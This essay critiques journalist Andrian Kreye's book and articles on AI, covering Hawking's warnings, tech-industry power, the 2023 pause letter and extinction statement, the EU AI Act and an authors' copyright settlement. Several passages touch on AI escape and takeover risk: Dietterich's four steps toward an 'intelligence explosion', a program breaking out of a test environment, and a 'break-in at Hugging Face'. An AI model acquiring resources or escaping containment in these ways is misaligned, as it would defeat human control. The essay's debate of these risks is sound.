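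Kreye justifies his advice by arguing that thirty years are long enough to have gained experience with these technologies. His own chapters make that experience less reassuring. The contents page describes Facebook as a "machine from hell" over which Mark Zuckerberg had long since lost control, and the next chapter deals with the part its algorithms played in a genocide in Southeast Asia. This loss of control also weakens a defence Kreye could have used in 2018, that the company could have changed its algorithms whenever it wanted. If a firm can lose control of a program that sorts posts, caution about more capable systems has to start before they are in use, when no one yet has experience with them.

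Experience can also mislead people about dangers they have never faced. *Künstliche Intelligenz außer Kontrolle?* (Heil, 2024), an interview with Karl von Wendt about the danger of uncontrollable AI, mentions that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman signed a warning shortly before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Kahneman was no expert on AI, but he knew the weaknesses of the human mind that make it hard to judge new risks of great scope. People estimate danger from what they have lived through, and nobody has lived through a catastrophe caused by AI. Feeling calm after thirty years of the internet is therefore poor evidence that such a catastrophe is unlikely, though this doesn't show that one is likely.

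Nor does Kreye say in the preface how much caution would be enough. He leaves the conclusions to his readers.

### What Hawking said

Kreye relies on Stephen Hawking for the view that nobody knows. Kreye thinks that problems with technology come mainly from misunderstandings, and gives two examples. The first is the slogan "Information wants to be free", which Stewart Brand started at a hackers' conference in 1984. Brand had also said that information wants to be expensive, because the right piece of it can change a life. He was describing a conflict between the two, but people remembered only the part about being free.

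The second is Hawking's view of AI. According to Kreye, the press usually quoted the physicist as if he had warned of humanity's imminent end, when he was expressing a basic principle of science, that nobody can know something for certain before it is proved. Kreye quotes a speech Hawking gave in Lisbon in 2017, a few months before his death. Hawking said that success in creating AI could be the biggest event in the history of civilisation or the worst, and "we just don't know". Among the dangers, he named autonomous weapons, new ways for the few to oppress the many, and damage to the economy. He also called himself an optimist.

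Kreye had been blunter three years earlier in his John Henry essay, which answered Edge's question for 2015. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, reprints the text of that question in its selection of essays, *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*. The text includes Hawking's sentence that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race".

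Kreye is right about the word "imminent". Hawking gave no date and said "could", so a headline that turned this into a prediction was wrong. But Hawking was still warning that humanity could end, and he did so again in his Lisbon speech. Even in Kreye's translation, Hawking lists the possibility that AI will destroy people, and says it could be the worst event in history unless people learn to prepare for the risks and avoid them. Hawking was arguing that people should prepare because they don't know what will happen. Kreye instead finds in the speech the principle that nothing is certain until someone proves it. That principle is better suited to a laboratory, because a catastrophe can't be fully proved until it happens. Like Brand's listeners, who kept half of what he said, Kreye has kept only part of Hawking's argument.

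Hawking's reasons also directly challenge Kreye's. In the 2014 BBC interview that the sentence comes from, Hawking said that an advanced AI could redesign itself ever faster, while people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. Kreye, in 2015, saw the billions of years behind the human mind as an advantage that no machine could make up. In an online discussion that same year, Hawking wrote that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence", a risk Kreye left out when he wrote of an "evil consciousness".

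### Silicon Valley as the East India Company

Kreye is more worried about the digital industry's power. He notes that undersea internet cables follow the trade routes of the 15th and 16th centuries, and he calls Silicon Valley the East India Company of the present. Around 1800 the British trading company had 200,000 men under arms and, by his account, more wealth and more soldiers than the Crown, which then stepped in, mainly with laws. Kreye thinks the digital industry has reached a similar point. In 2021 Amazon, Apple, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft together took in 1.4 trillion dollars, while the American military budget for 2022 was 766 billion.

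The figures do not support his claim that the industry is richer than the country it operates from. Revenue is what a company receives before paying for goods, wages and taxes. The five firms' profits were about 300 billion dollars, well below the military budget, which is only part of what the American government spends. The federal government's revenue in 2021 was about 4 trillion dollars.

The comparison with soldiers is weaker still. The East India Company conquered territory and collected taxes there. Meta cannot send troops to a country that blocks Facebook, and it depends on the courts of the states where it does business. This supports Kreye's case for law, because a company without an army is more likely to obey a parliament.

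The comparison works best in explaining where such power comes from. The trading company owed its monopoly to a royal charter. According to the contents page, Kreye's third chapter describes how "two young outsiders from the American South", evidently Bill Clinton and Al Gore, used laws to cement the foundations of the digital society. In both cases the state helped create power it later found alarming, and it can change the terms. In his chapter on Facebook, Kreye adds that the company has three billion users, more people than any nation or religion. They did not elect the company, but it sets rules for how they speak to one another.

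But regulation was slow to restrain the company. Parliament acted well before 1800, passing a first Regulating Act in 1773, after the company had almost gone bankrupt, and a second major law in 1784. The company's army kept growing under both. The Crown took over the government of India only in 1858, after a great rebellion. If the parallel holds, the first AI laws will probably be too weak.

Kreye's image also sets the company against the Crown, though the two were partners for most of that time. In *Silicon Empires*, Srnicek instead applies the language of empire to both large companies and powerful states, which try to steer the development of AI, take a share of its profits and use it as an instrument of power. A government that needs a company's models has less reason to restrain that company, and the figures in Kreye's preface do not reflect this problem.

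### The name "artificial intelligence"

Kreye blames part of the confusion about AI on its name. In 1989 he met Marvin Minsky, one of the field's two founding figures, at the Media Lab. In 1951 Minsky had built a machine called SNARC from vacuum tubes, electric motors and parts of a bomber's autopilot. Its forty artificial nerve cells learned to find a way through a simulated maze, like a rat looking for food. The machine received a reward for each correct move, and the cells stored the result. Kreye considers SNARC the beginning of machine learning and the first machine that seemed to people to have something like manners.

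Four years later John McCarthy asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a conference at Dartmouth College. According to Kreye, the conference was to be about Minsky's "stochastic neural analog reinforcement" computing, but no committee would have understood that phrase, so McCarthy called it artificial intelligence, which sounded like science fiction and creation. Kreye calls the term a first cloud of "fairy dust" that hid plain mathematics and statistics, and the start of the "mystification of a technology". In one of the book's mottoes, the linguist Emily Bender recommends saying "automation" instead, which is also the title of Kreye's eleventh chapter.

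The story is slightly too neat. The phrase he quotes is the name of a single machine, almost word for word what SNARC stands for. The proposal, which McCarthy wrote with Minsky and two others, covered much more, including language, abstraction and creativity. It rested on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. McCarthy later said that he also chose the name to keep his distance from Norbert Wiener's cybernetics. The name helped to sell the idea, but it was also a fair description of what the proposal aimed to do.

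Kreye does not follow his own advice. He calls AI a "new life form" in the silicon hearts of the machines and the digital world a fourth "big bang" of the human spirit. He also writes that these are the first machines to follow the rules of computer science instead of the laws of physics. But every chip obeys the laws of physics, and in 2018 Kreye himself expected physical limits, through the cost of electricity, to slow AI down. Changing the name would make little difference anyway, because a program that breaks out of a test environment does the same damage if people call it automation.

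### The chapters on AI and "digital humanism"

According to the contents page, the eleventh chapter describes how the debate about AI split into euphoric and apocalyptic camps twenty years before the boom and took on religious features that it never lost. The date is plausible, since Ray Kurzweil published *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999 and the programmer Bill Joy replied a year later with the essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*.

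The religious comparison, which Kreye had already drawn in 2015 and 2018, describes the debate less well. Many of the computer scientists whom MIRI excerpts from the 2015 Edge answers belong to neither camp, and they argue about mechanisms. Rodney Brooks thought fears of runaway AI baseless, because people see a program label a picture correctly and wrongly assume that it has the wider competence of a person who could do the same. Thomas Dietterich took the danger more seriously and broke it into four steps. For an "intelligence explosion", a system would have to

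1. carry out experiments on the world,
2. discover simplifying structures that make hard problems manageable,
3. design and build new computing mechanisms and algorithms, and
4. give these the autonomy and resources to repeat the process.

Dietterich considered only the fourth step dangerous and proposed limiting the resources that a system may pass on, which he thought easy in practice. That now looks too optimistic after the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. But his claim is not a religious one, because events can correct it.

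The last four chapters bring the story up to date. In chapter 21, AI reaches the world stage and a champion of the board game Go becomes the first person to encounter it "as a being". This is presumably Lee Sedol, who lost four of five games to Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo in 2016. In the second game, AlphaGo played a move that it estimated a human would choose about once in ten thousand times. Kreye's comparison of AI to a karaoke machine two years later does not account for such a move.

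The next chapter's "iPhone moment" was a common phrase at the time. Meckel and Steinacker, in *Alles überall auf einmal*, use it to mean that AI is available to everyone for the first time, and they too tell readers not to fear that it will do away with human beings. Kreye's chapter on superintelligence is summarized more mockingly: AI becomes the world's new operating system although it produces "a lot of nonsense". The joke, which applies the word for a mind beyond the human one to programs that made elementary mistakes, was fair about the chatbots of 2023 but has aged quickly.

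In the final chapter AI learns to recognise feelings, a struggle for control of the technology begins, and Europe declares itself the centre of a "digital humanism". The philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin and the writer Nathalie Weidenfeld had already used the term as a book title in 2018. The English edition, *Digital Humanism* (2022), calls for the humane use of digital tools at a time of growing discontent, including among the former heroes of internet companies. The computer scientist Hannes Werthner, in Vienna, gives the idea a more political form. According to *New Books on Digital Humanism* from TU Wien CAIML, an AI centre at Vienna's technical university, his version aims to shape and regulate technology so that it benefits people and nature. The centre also presents a secondary-school textbook that ties the concept to universal human rights.

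Few people would object to any of this, but the word "humane" does not settle whether an insurer may reward customers who let a machine choose their food, or who is liable when an AI agent does damage. Werthner at least specifies that the principle would take effect through regulation, which fits Kreye's story of the Crown and the company. Europe is in an awkward position, however, because it builds few of the leading systems and has to influence them from outside, through its laws and its value as a market. By Kreye's account in the ninth chapter, Germany invented the new AI and then gave up its place as the digital world's number two.

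## Articles and interviews since ChatGPT: the warning letters and regulation

In the eighteen months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers published two widely signed warnings about advanced AI, and the European Union adopted a law on the technology. Kreye kept writing about AI for the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, but much of the newspaper is behind a paywall. Short references to two later articles are freely available, one on payments to authors and one on the filmmaker Alexander Kluge. No statement by Kreye on the warnings or the law is readily available, so his book is the best guide to how he might judge them.

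### The call for a pause

The first warning was an open letter calling on all laboratories to accept a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier. The letter appeared on 29 March 2023, according to DW's *Tech experts call for 6-month pause on AI development* (2023). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by Max Tegmark, organised it, and the signatories included Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. Fortune (2023) quotes the demand that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

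The signatories argued that the laboratories were racing to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so the pause had to apply to everyone, and outsiders had to be able to verify it. The laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write joint safety protocols. Thomas Spaeing of the German association of data protection officers repeated this reasoning in a press release by BvD (2023), complaining that the necessary planning and risk management were not happening.

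That complaint bears directly on Kreye's 2018 article, which ended by praising the guidelines drawn up at Asilomar. Tegmark's institute had organised the Asilomar meeting, and six years later its letter cited the guidelines' call to plan advanced AI with great care and said this was not happening. The people behind the voluntary rules were now asking governments to step in.

An interview published by the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2023) argues against a pause in developing GPT-4's successors. Nobody could enforce one worldwide, and six months would be too short to put the proposed regulations into effect. It would be better to develop the technology step by step and adjust the safeguards along the way. Talk of AGI also distracts from the products now entering the market, and such a pause distracts from GPT-4 itself.

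The objection about enforcement is strong because, as Fortune noted, the letter did not explain how verification would work, and in 2023 no authority had the power to inspect training runs around the world. The charge of distraction is weaker, since the signatories also wrote about propaganda and lost jobs. Proceeding step by step is sensible as long as people can see and repair the mistakes. But the TUM interview includes the concession that probably nobody knows how to train extremely powerful systems so that they are always reliable and harmless, which was the signatories' main reason for wanting to stop.

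No leading laboratory paused. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023, before the six months were over.

### One sentence about extinction

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the second warning on 30 May 2023. It was a single 22-word sentence that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

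The statement was short so that people who disagreed about the remedy could still sign it. It gave no date or probability and did not mention a pause. The best case for it rests on a comparison with the other two dangers, pandemics and nuclear war. Governments stockpile vaccines and negotiate arms treaties without knowing whether either will come, because the loss would be enormous and irreparable. If the same holds for AI, even a small chance of extinction justifies preparing. The argument doesn't depend on a machine being conscious or evil, so Kreye's "nil" of 2015 does not answer it.

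Kreye comes closer to a reply in the preface to his book, where he ranks the end of humanity as the least of the worries about AI. But he is ranking the public's fears, while the signatories were ranking tasks for governments. People can reasonably worry more about their jobs than about a pandemic and still want the state to prepare for a pandemic.

Kreye's distrust of the industry also raises the question of why company heads would warn against their own products. Many people asked this again in September 2026, when AI companies called for a slower pace. Lagozinski (2026), in *Debatte über künstliche Intelligenz*, reports that experts do not think the request is altruistic. A company that is ahead can gain from rules that hold back its competitors, and warning that a product is dangerous can make it sound powerful. These motives are good reasons to look closely at what a company proposes,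 particularly at whether the limits would bind the company itself and who would check compliance. But they don't settle whether the danger is real, and many of the 2023 signatories were academics with no AI product to sell.

### The European law

The EU AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, sets duties according to risk. It bans some uses, such as scoring citizens by their social behaviour. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, lending or policing, must test and document them and enable human oversight. Companies that offer general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material. For the most powerful models, they must also assess and reduce risks to society and report serious incidents.

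The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties in August 2026. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and lending, and in August 2027 for AI built into products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the first date to December 2027 and the second to August 2028.

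The law broadly matches the book's argument for public rules over private power, and it covers several of the cases in Kreye's newspaper series. An AI system that sets prices for health insurance counts as high-risk, so an insurer like the one Spiekermann imagined would have to document it and keep people in charge of it. But the Act does not forbid insurers from offering a cheaper premium to customers who let Alexa choose their vegetables. Emotion recognition, which Kreye's last chapter presents as AI's next step, is illegal in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons, but it is mostly allowed elsewhere.

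The algorithms that worried Kreye most in 2018 are largely outside the Act. In June 2023 the European Parliament wanted to put the recommendation systems of the largest social networks on the high-risk list, but the final text left them out. The Digital Services Act of 2022 covers them instead. It requires large platforms to examine the risks their systems pose to elections and public health, and to offer users at least one feed that is not based on profiling.

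The AI Act is modest compared with the March letter. The risk assessments for the most powerful models resemble the safety protocols the signatories wanted, but a company does not need permission to train a larger model. A duty to report incidents can help regulators learn from events such as the break-in at Hugging Face, but only after the damage has happened.

### Payment for the authors of training data

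According to a summary by Perlentaucher, Kreye reported in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* in September 2025 that Anthropic would soon pay 500,000 authors 3,000 euros each because it had illegally used their books to train its model Claude.

The terms were slightly different. The settlement provided about 3,000 dollars per book for roughly half a million books, 1.5 billion dollars in all, and many authors have to share the money with their publishers. It also did not establish that an AI company must pay for learning from a book. In June 2025 the American judge in the case, William Alsup, had ruled that training on the books was "fair use", which needs no permission. Anthropic remained liable because it had downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries.

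Two months after Kreye's article, the regional court in Munich went further and decided that ChatGPT had infringed songwriters' rights by using their lyrics without a licence, as Perlentaucher records. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and lyricists, had brought the case. The model could reproduce the words of well-known songs almost exactly, so Kreye's image of the karaoke machine fits the case almost literally.

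The American settlement shows the strength and the limits of regulation by lawsuit. Anthropic had good reason to settle, because the rule against piracy was old, the victims were easy to identify, and American law allows damages of up to 150,000 dollars for each work deliberately copied. Yet investors had valued the company at 183 billion dollars that month, so the payment was less than one per cent of its value. Regulation by lawsuit also depends on someone who has suffered a loss and can sue afterwards. That works for authors, and probably for people unfairly refused a loan by an algorithm, but it cannot work for the danger in the May statement, because an effective rule against that danger has to apply beforehand.

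### Alexander Kluge's "last adventure"

Kreye's other article is about an artist who welcomed AI, the writer and film director Alexander Kluge, who died in late March 2026, aged 94. In the essay, written for the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, Kreye called AI Kluge's "last adventure", according to DLD. Kluge had discussed the technology at the Munich conference in January. He used the meetings there to sketch out projects with other artists, among them Refik Anadol, who makes large installations with machine learning. In his book *Der Konjunktiv der Bilder* (2024), Kluge treated an image generator as a "virtual camera" for making pictures of things that might have happened.

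Kreye expected this relationship between artist and machine in 2015, when he wrote that no computer would ever replace an artist. But Kluge had been making films and writing books for some sixty years and did not need to compete with an image generator for commissions. An illustrator at the start of a career does, and in office work, too, it is beginners who have lost ground so far.
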